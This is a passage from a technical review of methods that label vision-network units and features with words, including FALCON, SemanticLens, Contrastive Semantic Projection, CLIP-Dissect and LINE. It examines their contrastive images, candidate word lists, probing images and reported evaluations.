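Suppose a unit has 12 crops and every caption has a CLIP score of 0.30. A word that appears in the captions of eight crops has a Word Score of 8 × 0.30 / 12 = 0.20. A word that appears for four crops scores 0.10 and passes the threshold, while a word that appears for three scores 0.075 and fails. The Word Score is therefore roughly the share of crops whose captions contain the word, multiplied by a typical CLIP score. At these values, a word must appear for a little over a quarter of the crops to pass.

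CLIP scores only whole captions here, so if the best caption for a crop is "shaggy white dog on a lawn", "lawn" gets the same score from that crop as "shaggy". Averaging over crops corrects this when the surroundings vary from image to image, but a word for something that appears beside the unit's concept in most of the images keeps a high score.

### Contrastive images in FALCON

To find these companions, FALCON looks for images on which the rest of the layer behaves as it does on the highly activating images, while unit i stays weak:

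L_i = { j : h_ji < ε and h_j,−i · h_μ ≥ β }

Here h_j,−i is image j's list of activations without unit i, and h_μ is the average of these lists over the highly activating images. Kalibhat and colleagues set ε to the unit's mean activation and β to 0.7. The similarity between images comes from the model under study, not from CLIP. FALCON then extracts words from the contrastive images in the same way, but without cropping, and discards every word it finds there.

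FALCON's main example is a unit that responds to komondors, dogs with long white coats that hang in cords. The Word Scores were 0.37 for "white", 0.30 for "dog", 0.29 for "shaggy", 0.26 for "coat", 0.20 for "komondor" and 0.16 for "corded". FALCON discarded "white" and "dog", the two highest-scoring words, because they also appeared for the contrastive images, and kept the other four. For another unit, the contrastive images were vans and similar vehicles. The remaining words included "ambulance" and "side", and Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to the side view of an emergency vehicle.

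"Dog" correctly describes the komondor images, and FALCON removes it only because it doesn't distinguish them from similar images that activate the unit weakly. FALCON's labels are therefore relative, like CLIP-Dissect's, but CLIP-Dissect doesn't make this comparison.

The rule for contrastive images also works worst on the units that are hardest to label. The product h_j,−i · h_μ can't exceed the length of h_μ, which is small when the lists it averages are dissimilar. If a unit's highly activating images fall into two equal groups, with every list in one group at right angles to every list in the other, the length of h_μ is at most about 0.71, so almost no image can reach a product of 0.7. FALCON then finds few or no contrastive images, and the words from the unit's captions go through unfiltered.

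### Units without a label, and groups of units

Kalibhat and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the final-layer units had more than ten images above α. The share varied widely across seven ResNet-50 models. Among the six self-supervised models, it was 25.6% for BYOL, 21.9% for SimCLR, 17.7% for MoCo, 16.7% for DINO, 8.0% for SimSiam and 6.0% for SwaV. For the model trained on class labels, it was 0.68%, or about 14 of 2,048 units.

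The threshold is very strict. For the ResNet-50 with class labels, α was 0.27, so a unit had to account for at least 0.27², or about 7%, of the squared length of an image's activation vector. The 20% therefore reflects how rarely one unit dominates the final layer. A unit below the threshold may still have a concept that a person could name, and some units that pass have no obvious concept, such as a DINO unit that responded strongly to both mushrooms and water towers.

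Kalibhat and colleagues found that such mixed units can often be interpreted in pairs. DINO's unit 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and unit 1927 to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activate both show only the texture of morels. The images that strongly activate both units 763 and 1007 show coral reefs.

To find such groups automatically, FALCON lists the units above α for each probing image and puts images with identical lists together. It keeps a group of units if more than ten images share that list and the average CLIP similarity between those images is above a cutoff. It then labels the group as it would label a single unit, except that it crops each image to the region where the units' heat maps overlap and requires all the units in the group to activate weakly on the contrastive images. It found 293 interpretable groups in SimCLR and 91 in the ResNet-50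 trained with class labels. Some groups have as many as nine units, but many have only one or two.

Kalibhat and colleagues say that groups explain more of the representation than single units do. At the same α, however, groups can't add new units. Every group has more than ten images, and each image activates all the group's units above α, so each unit already passes the test for single units. Groups can separate the meanings of mixed units, but covering more units requires a lower α, which Kalibhat and colleagues say groups allow. They seem to have lowered it, since they have 91 groups in a model where only about 14 units pass the single-unit test. The cutoff on CLIP similarity also means that CLIP helps choose which groups count as interpretable before it helps name them.

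### The user study

Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON's words with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 93 units, three participants saw the highly activating crops, the contrastive images and FALCON's six top-ranked words. They judged which words were related to the first set of images and not to the second. A word's label depended on whether at least 65% of participants, meaning two of the three, had picked it. The paper describes the task once as picking the related words and once as picking the unrelated ones. If participants picked the unrelated words, a word counted as related unless at least two people rejected it, so a careless participant who clicked nothing would have made FALCON's words look more accurate.

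The study's main result is a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84 for the top five words. Kalibhat and colleagues counted each unit's top five words as FALCON's predictions and the sixth as rejected. The published percentages fit 93 units with six words each, or 558 words, although the text gives 600. On that count, participants accepted 470 of the 558 words (84.2%), including 398 of the 465 predicted words, which gives a precision of 85.6% and a recall of 84.7% (398 of 470). Picking five of the six words at random would give an expected precision of 84.2% and a recall of 83.3%, so the reported figures are barely better than chance. Recall also excludes any concept that FALCON failed to propose.

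Participants accepted 84% of the words, which is the more useful result. The ranking carries some information, since they accepted the top word for 94.6% of units and the sixth for 77.4%. Words that every participant accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for words that nobody accepted.

In a second study, participants saw descriptions of 115 units from three methods and chose the one for each unit that best fitted the highly activating images but not the contrastive ones. They chose FALCON's 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. FALCON selects descriptions by this same criterion, while the other two methods don't use contrastive images. The result shows that contrast produces more distinctive descriptions, which was FALCON's aim. Neither study tested whether the units respond to the same concepts in new images.

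### Transferring labels to another model

Kalibhat and colleagues also tried to reuse FALCON's labels for a second model without running FALCON again. They trained a matrix Z that predicts the labelled model's activations from the new model's activations on the same images:

minimise ‖Zᵀ H_target − H_source‖²

H_source holds the activations of the labelled model and H_target those of the new one. The method gives each labelled unit's words to the units of the new model whose weights for it in Z are more than four standard deviations above the mean weight.

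They transferred labels from SimCLR to MoCo and show seven examples in which the top images of the MoCo units match the words, but they don't measure how often the transfer works. SimCLR's komondor unit corresponds to MoCo's units 139 and 417, and a SimCLR unit with the words "pineapple", "fruit" and "tropical" corresponds to units 139 and 246. Unit 139 appears in both pairs, so "komondor" can't fully describe it, and the transferred label applies to the pair of units together.

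### Scoring an averaged embedding

SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, drops the captions and scores a list of texts directly. It takes a unit's top 30 images and crops each one to the part that matters for the unit, using a method that traces the activation back to the input. It embeds the crops with a CLIP-type model F and averages the results:

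ϑ_k = (1/30) Σ F(x), over the 30 crops x of unit k

The score of a candidate text t is its cosine similarity with this average, minus that of an empty text template:

score(t, k) = cos(T_t, ϑ_k) − cos(T_empty, ϑ_k)

The second term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which text scores highest. It does determine whether the unit gets a label, because SemanticLens leaves a unit unlabelled if no candidate scores higher than the empty text. It also affects searches for a concept across all units, because it differs from unit to unit.

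If the crops' embeddings have equal lengths, this score ranks texts by their average CLIP score over the 30 crops, much as WPMI's first term does. Unlike WPMI, SemanticLens uses crops and doesn't correct for the rest of the layer, so its labels don't depend on the other units. However, the score doesn't penalize a concept that only appears beside the unit's own. Suppose a unit responds to cartons, and 24 of its 30 crops also contain a cat. "Cat" scores 0.27 on those 24 and 0.15 on the other six, an average of 0.246. "Carton" scores 0.24 on all 30, so the unit gets the label "cat".

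The average can also mislead when a unit responds to two unrelated things, because the average embedding falls somewhere between them and may match neither. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure a unit's "clarity", the average cosine similarity between pairs of its crops, which is low when the crops have no common theme.

Something that often appears beside an object can also be the right label for a unit. Dreyer and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found three units that mattered for the class "ox" but matched none of their candidate texts better than the empty text. By looking at the units' images, they found that one responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart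 without an ox. The network's "ox" output clearly distinguished pictures containing only one of these from real photographs of oxen. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time. A method that always discards the background would mislabel such units, so the label has to depend on how the unit responds when one thing appears without the other.

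### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Contrastive Semantic Projection, from April 2026, adds this evidence to SemanticLens, and the two projects share four researchers. For each of a unit's top 30 images x⁺, it finds a partner x⁻: the image most similar to x⁺ in CLIP's space among those that activate the unit below its mean. It then removes part of the partner's embedding from the embedding of x⁺:

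v(γ) = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

Here φ is the CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets are the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine similarity. The parameter γ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much to remove. With γ = 0 the embedding stays as it was. With γ = 1 the result is at right angles to the partner's embedding, so nothing in that direction remains. The method adds up the 30 results, weighting each by the unit's activation on x⁺, and picks the text with the largest inner product with the sum:

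s(t, γ) = ⟨Σ a(x⁺) v(γ), φ(t)⟩

An example with invented numbers shows how the projection can help and how it can go wrong. The embedding of a carton image is 0.6 in the direction of "carton" and 0.8 in the direction of "cat", and the two directions are at right angles. Its partner image shows only a cat. The embedding of an elephant image is 0.64 in a general "animal" direction, 0.48 in a direction specific to elephants and 0.60 in a savanna direction. Its partner shows another animal on the savanna, with 0.8 for animal and 0.6 for savanna. The text "elephant" is 0.8 animal and 0.6 elephant-specific. The text "elephant tree", which names a plant, is 0.6 elephant-specific, with the rest in a plant direction. The table gives the score of each text for one image.

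| Unit's concept | Candidate text | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | "carton" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Carton | "cat" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Elephant | "elephant" | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Elephant | "elephant tree" | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The projection corrects the carton label at either setting. For the elephant, full projection also removes the general animal direction, which is part of the meaning of "elephant", so the plant label scores highest. The elephant example is modelled on a sparse-autoencoder feature for elephants reported in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, and the method labelled the feature "elephant tree" at γ = 1 and "African elephant" at γ = 0.5.

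The general reason is visible in a simple model. Suppose an image's embedding is αc + βf, where c is the unit's concept and f is the companion, both of length 1, and the partner's embedding is exactly f. Then

v(γ) = αc + (1 − γ) βf − γα ⟨c, f⟩ f

The middle term is what remains of the companion, and it disappears at γ = 1. The last term, whose α is missing from the published version, removes the part of the concept that overlaps with the companion, and it grows with γ. A large γ is safe for "carton" and "cat" because they overlap little, but it would remove much of "elephant" when the companion is "other savanna animals", because those overlap a lot.

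### Does the projection escape FALCON's problems?

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* raises two main objections to FALCON. FALCON can delete a word completely even when it is partly right, and its thresholds for activation and CLIP similarity are highly sensitive to the choice of model and dataset. Moving from single units to groups also adds a search over combinations of units.

The projection partly addresses the first objection, because it can lower a word's score without eliminating the word. But the elephant label shows that it can still remove a correct word, and the replacement may be worse. FALCON can only return words from captions that matched the highly activating images, so after losing "dog" it still had "komondor". The projection method ranks a long fixed list, in these experiments the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, so some name always ranks first,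 even if it fits the remaining embedding poorly.

The method drops the threshold α, so it can label any unit. It still defines "weakly activating" by the unit's mean activation, as FALCON does, and it adds γ. On a generated-image test, γ = 1 was best for the channels of a ResNet-50 and 0.9 for one set of sparse-autoencoder features, but much lower values were best for skin images. How to choose γ in a principled way is an open problem, according to the paper. The method has fewer settings than FALCON, but its results still depend on the model and the dataset.

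The evidence that it labels more units than FALCON is also weak. The main experiments used the 200 units with the highest mean activation in each model, so they don't cover units that rarely respond strongly. They also replaced FALCON with a stand-in that subtracts a text's similarity to the contrastive images from its similarity to the highly activating ones. The projection beat this stand-in on both models tested. One likely reason is that subtraction removes too much. If an image and its partner have a similarity of 0.8, subtracting the partner's whole embedding leaves −0.2 in the partner's direction, which penalises texts that fit the partner, while full projection leaves 0.

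Both methods also have a limitation that no setting can remove. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, its contrastive images will probably show cats without cartons, and removing the shared concepts leaves "carton". That label would also be correct for a unit that responds to any carton. Telling the two units apart requires images of empty cartons.

### The melanoma case study

The skin-image experiment tests the method on images that look much more alike. It uses ISIC 2019, a set of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a CLIP-type model for skin images. The researchers labelled 64 of the autoencoder's features, using 16 highly activating and 16 contrastive images for each. The basic candidate list held only the dataset's eight diagnoses. GPT 5.2, a general model from OpenAI, added phrases to this list, based either on the highly activating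 images alone or on both sets.

To judge the labels, they correlated each feature's activations on other images with the scores that DermLIP, another CLIP-type model for skin, gave the feature's label on the same images. The table shows the average correlation, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Eight diagnoses only | Plus phrases from highly activating images | Plus phrases from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
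| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Projection, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Projection, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

With only the eight diagnoses, full projection gave the worst labels. The average similarity between the highly activating and contrastive images was 0.96. For a pair that similar, full projection leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28, with only about 8% of the original squared length. The label then depends entirely on this remainder, so any noise in it has a larger effect.

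With phrases from both sets, the projection at γ = 0.5 had the highest average, 2.4 points above CLIP-Dissect. Each of the two averages has a standard error of about 2.2, and 0.5 was the best of ten values that the researchers tried on the same 64 features with that list. The evidence is stronger that the projection method gained much more than CLIP-Dissect did from the extra phrases.

Two features show what contrastive images can add. One had hair in all its top images. With phrases written from those images alone, every method labelled it "hair shafts present". With phrases written from both the top and contrastive images, the projection and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs". Several methods labelled the other feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. The contrastive images were taken with the same technique, and only the projection chose a label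 for something on the body, "longitudinal nail streaks".

### When similar images are the wrong contrast

An independent test suggests that similar real images may not always be a good contrast. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) asked a multimodal language model to label a feature from its strongly activating images and different kinds of contrasting images. They then tested whether the model could use the label to predict which new images activate the feature. They used computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite photographs. The table gives their F1 scores with GPT-4.1. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing would score 50.

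| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random weakly activating images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Most similar real images | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Using the most similar real images for contrast gave worse labels than using random ones on all three datasets, and worse labels than using no contrasting images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that pairs of real images which differ only in the concept are rare. They also trained an image generator to make such pairs. These counterfactuals improved the labels for faces, where a hat or glasses can easily be removed, but worsened them for tissue and satellite images, where it is unclear what a picture of open water should look like without the water.

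This result doesn't apply directly to the projection method, because it concerns labels written by a language model and because Meissen and colleagues chose their similar images differently, by looking for the real images closest to a version of the representation with the concept turned down. But it conflicts with a finding in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, where similar contrastive images helped all but one of the language models tested to write better labels for features of a CLIP model on everyday photographs. The kind of image may explain the difference. A large collection of everyday photographs is likely to contain a cat without a carton, but the nearest match to a tissue sample may differ from it in many ways at once, or may show a weaker form of the same concept.

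## How much does the list of candidate words decide?

CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and the projection method can only return texts on their candidate lists. FALCON has a larger stock of words because it takes them from web captions, but it can't return a word that isn't in those captions. When the right word is missing, CLIP-Dissect returns the listed word that scores best on the unit's images. That word may be a synonym, a broader term or the name of something else in the same images.

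*LINE* shows several methods' labels side by side for some units. CLIP-Dissect, with its usual 20,000 words, labelled four of these units "juvenile", while LINE labelled them "sea lion", "ptarmigan", "American coot" and "marsh bird species". CLIP-Dissect's list almost certainly contains "bird", but SoftWPMI penalizes words that also fit many other units in the layer. "Ptarmigan" is specific enough to avoid that penalty, but it is probably not among the 20,000 most common words.

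A unit can get a bad label even when a better word is on the list. CLIP-Dissect labelled a probable stripe detector "zebra" even though its list included "stripes", a label it gave to another unit, in a ResNet-50.

### Five lists, one set of images

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect of the list on the labels of the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the ImageNet validation set as the probing images throughout and changed only the list. For each list, they computed the average similarity between each unit's chosen label and its true class name, once with mpnet and once with CLIP's text encoder.

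| Concept set | Number of entries | mpnet similarity | CLIP text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | about 1,200 | 0.420 | 0.739 |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 0.416 | 0.746 |
| Common English words | 10,000 | 0.470 | 0.766 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.526 | 0.790 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

The mpnet column is more informative because the CLIP measure scores good and bad labels within a narrow range. Network Dissection's labels for the same units, for example, score only 0.295 on mpnet but 0.693 on the CLIP measure.

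Longer lists of common words gave better labels, and the gain from 10,000 to 20,000 words was as large as the gain from 3,000 to 10,000, so 20,000 may not be enough. But length is not the main factor. Broden's list did as well as a list of common words more than twice as long, and the shortest list, the class names, did far better than the rest.

The class names do so well because they include the correct label for each unit. CLIP-Dissect only has to choose from 1,000 names, and it picks the right one for 95% of the units. That is still a strong result, since random guessing would be right once in a thousand times and many of the names are similar, such as those of the 118 dog breeds. It shows that a unit's activations and CLIP's scores agree well enough to identify the right class when that class is on the list. It is weak evidence of how well the method labels hidden units, because nobody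 knows the right words for them and some of those words may be missing from the list.

With the class-name list, 95% of the labels are exactly right and the mean similarity is 0.975. An exactly right label has a similarity of 1, so the other 5% must average about 0.49. On this measure, a wrong class name is therefore, on average, about as close to the correct name as a label from the 20,000-word list.

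Part of the difference between 0.526 and 0.975 may come from poor choices among the available words rather than from missing words. For the class "great white heron", the best possible label from a list of single words is "heron", which would score below 1 even if CLIP-Dissect chose perfectly. A fair ceiling for each list would be the similarity between each class name and the closest entry in the list. Oikarinen and Weng don't report that ceiling, so we can't tell from their test how much a better similarity function could raise the score without new words.

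Broden has the same problem with a network trained on scenes. Its labels include the names of only 267 of the 365 scene classes in Places365, so Oikarinen and Weng had to leave out the other 98 when they measured accuracy with Broden's list.

### Synonyms, phrases and levels of generality

A long list contains many near-synonyms, but they barely lower each other's probabilities in CLIP-Dissect's softmax because its scale, a = 10, is low. Suppose "sofa" has a CLIP score of 0.28 for a photograph and 999 other words have scores of 0.18. At a = 10, "sofa" gets a probability of 0.0027, whether or not the list also contains "couch" with the same score. At a = 100, the scale that CLIP's own classifier uses, adding "couch" cuts the probability of "sofa" from 0.96 to 0.49. Tiny differences in score still decide which synonym becomes the label in CLIP-Dissect.

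Other projects prune their lists anyway. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares the CLIP text embeddings of all pairs of words to reduce redundancy. Its method needs a short list because it searches over combinations of concepts, which would take too long with a long list. It also tests whether the list is too short by erasing every listed concept at once and counting how often the vision model's prediction changes. If many predictions stay the same, the model relies on something the list doesn't name. A test like this would be useful for CLIP-Dissect too, because it needs no known labels. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names the features of a modified CLIP model using a list of 98,619 words built to have little overlap in meaning.

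*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) favours the opposite policy. It describes directions inside CLIP's own weights as weighted mixtures of a few concepts, and it compares four sources of concepts:

- 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT
- 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are frequent in web captions
- WordNet, a large database of English words
- ConceptNet, with more than 1.3 million entries including synonyms and variants

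ConceptNet gave the closest approximations, but this is weaker evidence for long lists than it seems, because a method with more vectors to mix can nearly always get closer to a given direction, whether or not the chosen words describe what the direction does. A better argument for a broad list is that CLIP has directions for nudity and violence, which a method can't name if its list lacks such words.

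Choosing how general a label should be is a separate problem, because "animal", "dog" and "komondor" can all be true of the same images. A frequency list has many general words and few names of species, while ImageNet's class names include many species and few general words. *LINE*, which starts from ImageNet's names, labelled two units that matter for the class "daisy" as "ground beetle" and "sulphur-crested cockatoo". *CFM* (2026) arranges sparse-autoencoder features in a hierarchy to deal with generality. It labels a feature with the word whose CLIP text embedding lies closest to the feature's direction. If the feature sits below a broader one, *CFM* first offsets its direction by that of the broader feature, to get a label for what the narrower feature adds. People's own one- or two-word descriptions were closer to these labels than to random ones, but this is a weak test.

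A one-word label also fails when a unit responds to a combination of two concepts. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which uses a language model to explain units, examined 512 units near the output of CLIP's image encoder. Some responded to written text about one subject, such as video games. The word "text" or "games" alone would not describe such a unit.

A single word can also be ambiguous. CLIP-Dissect labelled an early ResNet-50 unit "orange", and only MILAN's description of the same unit, "Orange areas in picture", makes clear that the label refers to the colour. Putting the word in a phrase before CLIP embeds it could settle the meaning, and could also improve the scores in general, as a template did for CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Oikarinen and Weng report no test of such wordings, so the size of the effect on unit labels is unknown.

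### Searching over pairs of words

The simplest way to get phrases from a list of words is to join them. Oikarinen and Weng tried this with pairs of words, treating each pair as a new candidate text. A list of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs, which is too many to score for every unit, so they only looked at pairs of each unit's 100 best single words. This leaves 4,950 pairs per unit if order doesn't matter.

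The shortcut assumes that each word in a good phrase is also a good label on its own. This is reasonable for "green court", where both words fit the pictures, but it fails for phrases that mean something different from their separate words. For a unit that responds to hot dogs, "hot" may not be among the 100 best words, and then the search never tries "hot dog". Oikarinen and Weng show results for two units and call them promising, but say the search still needs to become faster and more consistent. They don't measure whether pairs are better labels than single words.

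### Letting a model write the candidates

A model that can describe pictures can write candidate words for each unit from the images that strongly activate it, and CLIP can then choose among them. *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) also combines CLIP with open-ended labels, but it changes how it selects words rather than where they come from. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, it uses CLIP to match highly activating images with text labels. It chooses concepts with an "adaptive" version of cosine similarity and a threshold, which can let several words through, whereas CLIP-Dissect returns only the best one.

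*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which generates its own candidates, but CLIP never scores them as texts. The method first adds crops of the unit's top images to the probing set, so that small details can appear among the highly activating images. The BLIP model then captions each of these images. The language model GPT-3.5, given only the captions, summarises what most of them share in five candidate descriptions.

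To choose among the five, Describe-and-Dissect makes ten pictures of each with an image generator, runs all 50 through the vision model and ranks them by the unit's activation. Each candidate j then gets the score

score(j) = (5 − rank of j) · E_j

The rank of j is its position among the five candidates, based on how high its best five pictures ranked among the 50. E_j is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the candidate's pictures and of the unit's original top images. CLIP compares images with images here, and its influence is small. If ranks run from 1 to 5, the factor is 4 for the first candidate and 3 for the second, so the second can win only if its E is more than a third larger, for example above 0.80 when the first has 0.60.

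The generated pictures can reveal that the captions describe an object that only appears alongside the unit's concept. Suppose a unit responds to cardboard boxes, but BLIP's captions all mention cats. One candidate may be "cats" and another "cats in cardboard boxes", and pictures of cats alone won't activate the unit. But if no candidate mentions the box, the method can only choose the best of five wrong descriptions. A short list written for one unit can miss its concept just as a long general list can.

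### New candidates on an old list

An experiment in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* comes closest to the scheme in which a model proposes labels and CLIP selects among them. The researchers started with the roughly 21,000 class names of ImageNet-21k and added labels that InternVL3, a model that reads images and writes text, had proposed for the units under study. In one version InternVL3 received only each unit's highly activating images, and in the other it also received the contrastive images. Five variants of CLIP-based labelling then selected labels from the longer list for 200 units in each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders.

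The researchers scored each label by generating images of it and dividing the unit's mean activation on those images by its highest activation on the probing images. Averaged over the methods and models, the score was about 38.3% with the class names alone, 41.4% with the labels written from highly activating images, and 42.3% with the labels written from both sets. The paper reports these gains as 8.01% and 10.26%, which are relative increases, so the average score rose by only three or four percentage points.

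When labels written from both sets of images were added to the list, the methods chose one of them in 1,471 of 4,000 cases (37%), although the additions were a small part of the list. InternVL3 wrote three labels per unit in an earlier test, and at that rate it would have added at most 600 entries for each model, or less than 3% of the list. The 21,000 original names are for kinds of things, and they don't include "green court" or "natural forest setting".

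A better list helps only if the scoring method picks the better word. One ResNet-101 unit responds to trees in natural scenery. Once "natural forest setting" was on the list, the projection method chose it with full projection, and images of it activated the unit at 25% of its maximum. CLIP-Dissect chose "dolmen", a prehistoric stone tomb, from the same list, and images of dolmens activated the unit at 2%.

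The skin-image experiment shows the same thing more strongly. With the phrases written from both sets of images, CLIP-Dissect switched to an added phrase for 57 of the 64 features, but the average correlation between its labels and the activations rose by only 1.4 points out of 100.

### LINE: a language model proposes and the unit responds

*LINE* (April 2026) does not use CLIP in its search. A language model suggests one word at a time, and *LINE* scores each word by the unit's response to generated images of it. Earlier scores can then guide later suggestions.

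The search starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names and records the unit's activations on 50 photographs of each class. The five highest-scoring names go onto a scoreboard with five others chosen at random to widen the search. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then makes five pictures for each of the ten names, and the unit's mean activation on a name's pictures becomes that name's score.

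In each of ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, is given the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. Its instructions forbid it to repeat its earlier proposals. The generator draws the new concept, and the concept is added to the scoreboard with a score based on the unit's response. At the end, the language model is given the three best concepts and proposes a more general one that covers them. This concept is tested in the same way. The label is the concept with the highest score.

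The published example is a unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Its highest-scoring starting words were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model linked all three to exercise equipment and proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No later proposal scored nearly as high, and the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

### How many concepts were missing?

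The researchers labelled 100 units in each of six networks and recorded the source of each winning label. On average, the language model had written the winning label for 25% of the units, and the highest share they report is 44%. They present this as the proportion of concepts that predefined vocabularies miss.

That count uses the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its vocabulary, a much shorter list than CLIP-Dissect normally uses. In the paper, LINE labelled one ResNet-50 unit "turtle", which is not an ImageNet class name because ImageNet lists only particular kinds of turtle. CLIP-Dissect chose the same word from its list of 20,000. The share of units that a long list would fail to describe could therefore be much smaller than 25%.

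The count also depends on the search's own score. A new word wins if its five pictures activate the unit more on average than those of any other candidate on the scoreboard. An average over five pictures is noisy, so picking the highest of about twenty favours words whose pictures happened to activate the unit strongly.

Comparing the full search with a version that stops after scoring the initial class names gives some idea of how much the new words help. One test measures how often a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The class names alone scored 0.90 and the full search 0.95. A second test uses SigLIP to score real photographs against the label, then correlates those scores with the unit's activations. The average correlation was 0.045 with the class names and 0.047 with the full search. The new words are clearly better at producing pictures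 that activate the unit, which is what the search optimises, but barely better at predicting its response to ordinary photographs.

Joining the three highest-scoring concepts with "and" produced a larger gain on the photograph test, raising the correlation to 0.072. The researchers kept the single label as their main result because joined labels can be overcomplicated or consist of synonyms.

The starting list still matters even when a method can invent words. With a random tenth of the class names, the language model wrote the winning label for up to 58% of units, so it made up for some of the loss. The generated-image score fell by at most 0.06, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness, but that score is close to its maximum of 1, so it isn't very informative. The increase in a unit's mean activation from ordinary photographs to the generated images fell by 21% to 34%, depending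 on the network. For one unit tied to the class "bathing cap", the search ended at "graduation attire" with low activations, which the researchers attribute to starting words unrelated to the unit.

Comparisons between labelling methods also depend on the list. The researchers found that the CoSy benchmark had added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to the lists of two competing methods, one of them CLIP-Dissect, and that this raised their scores. They removed the additions for their own comparison, so CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common words, while LINE began with the names of the classes that several of the tested networks had learned to recognise. Part of any difference between the two methods there comes from their lists.

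## How much do the probing images decide?

A labelling method can describe a unit only through the images it feeds to the network. If no image contains a heron, the method has no record of how the unit responds to herons. CLIP-based methods need no annotated images, so a user can change either the images or the word list without changing the other. Oikarinen and Weng tested both changes and found that the images mattered at least as much as the length of the list.

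### Four sets of images for one network

Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 output units of their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with four sets of probing images. The table gives the results for SoftWPMI, with the class names as candidate labels in the accuracy column and the 20,000 common words in the mpnet column.

| Probing images | Number of images | Accuracy | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
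| CIFAR-100 training set | 50,000 | 46.2% | 0.366 |
| Broden | about 63,300 | 70.5% | 0.395 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 95.0% | 0.526 |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | about 113,300 | 95.4% | 0.523 |

The number of images doesn't explain the differences, since CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet validation set are the same size but give accuracies 49 points apart. The ImageNet photographs come from the same source as the network's training images and show every class, while the CIFAR-100 pictures lack most of the classes and are only 32 pixels wide. The test can't separate the effects of source, class coverage and resolution.

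Switching the probing images from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet raised the mpnet similarity by 0.16 when the word list had 20,000 words. Lengthening the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words, with ImageNet images, raised it by 0.11.

Adding Broden to the ImageNet images changed SoftWPMI's accuracy by only 0.4 points, or four units. SoftWPMI uses only a unit's top 100 images, so adding photographs that barely activate the unit doesn't change that set. Plain cosine similarity uses every image, and its accuracy fell from 15.9% to 11.4% when Broden was added. With SoftWPMI, a broad mixture of images seems safer than a narrow set, because irrelevant images do little harm and the mixture may reveal a response that the narrow set would miss.

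The choice of images also affects what researchers can conclude from the labels. *From Colors to Classes* compared vision transformers before and after further training on pictures of blood cells, using ImageNet and Broden as the probing images. Afterwards, more units had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects and activities. The paper interprets this as the networks forgetting concepts that the new task doesn't need. That may be right, but a unit that had learned to detect a type of blood cell could also get a colour label, because the probing images contain no blood cells.

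### Herons found from dolphins and dinosaurs

CLIP-Dissect can find the right label even when the probing images don't show the concept. The CIFAR-100 training set has no pictures of dogs or birds. Using these images, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 output units for dog breeds (39%) and the correct species to 22 of the 59 for birds (37%). Guessing at random among the dog breeds for the dog units, and among the bird species for the bird units, would give about one correct label in each group. CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

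Network Dissection can't label a unit with a concept that never appears in the probing images, because the overlap between the unit's mask and that concept is zero. MILAN is also unlikely to do so, since it describes the images that activate the unit most.

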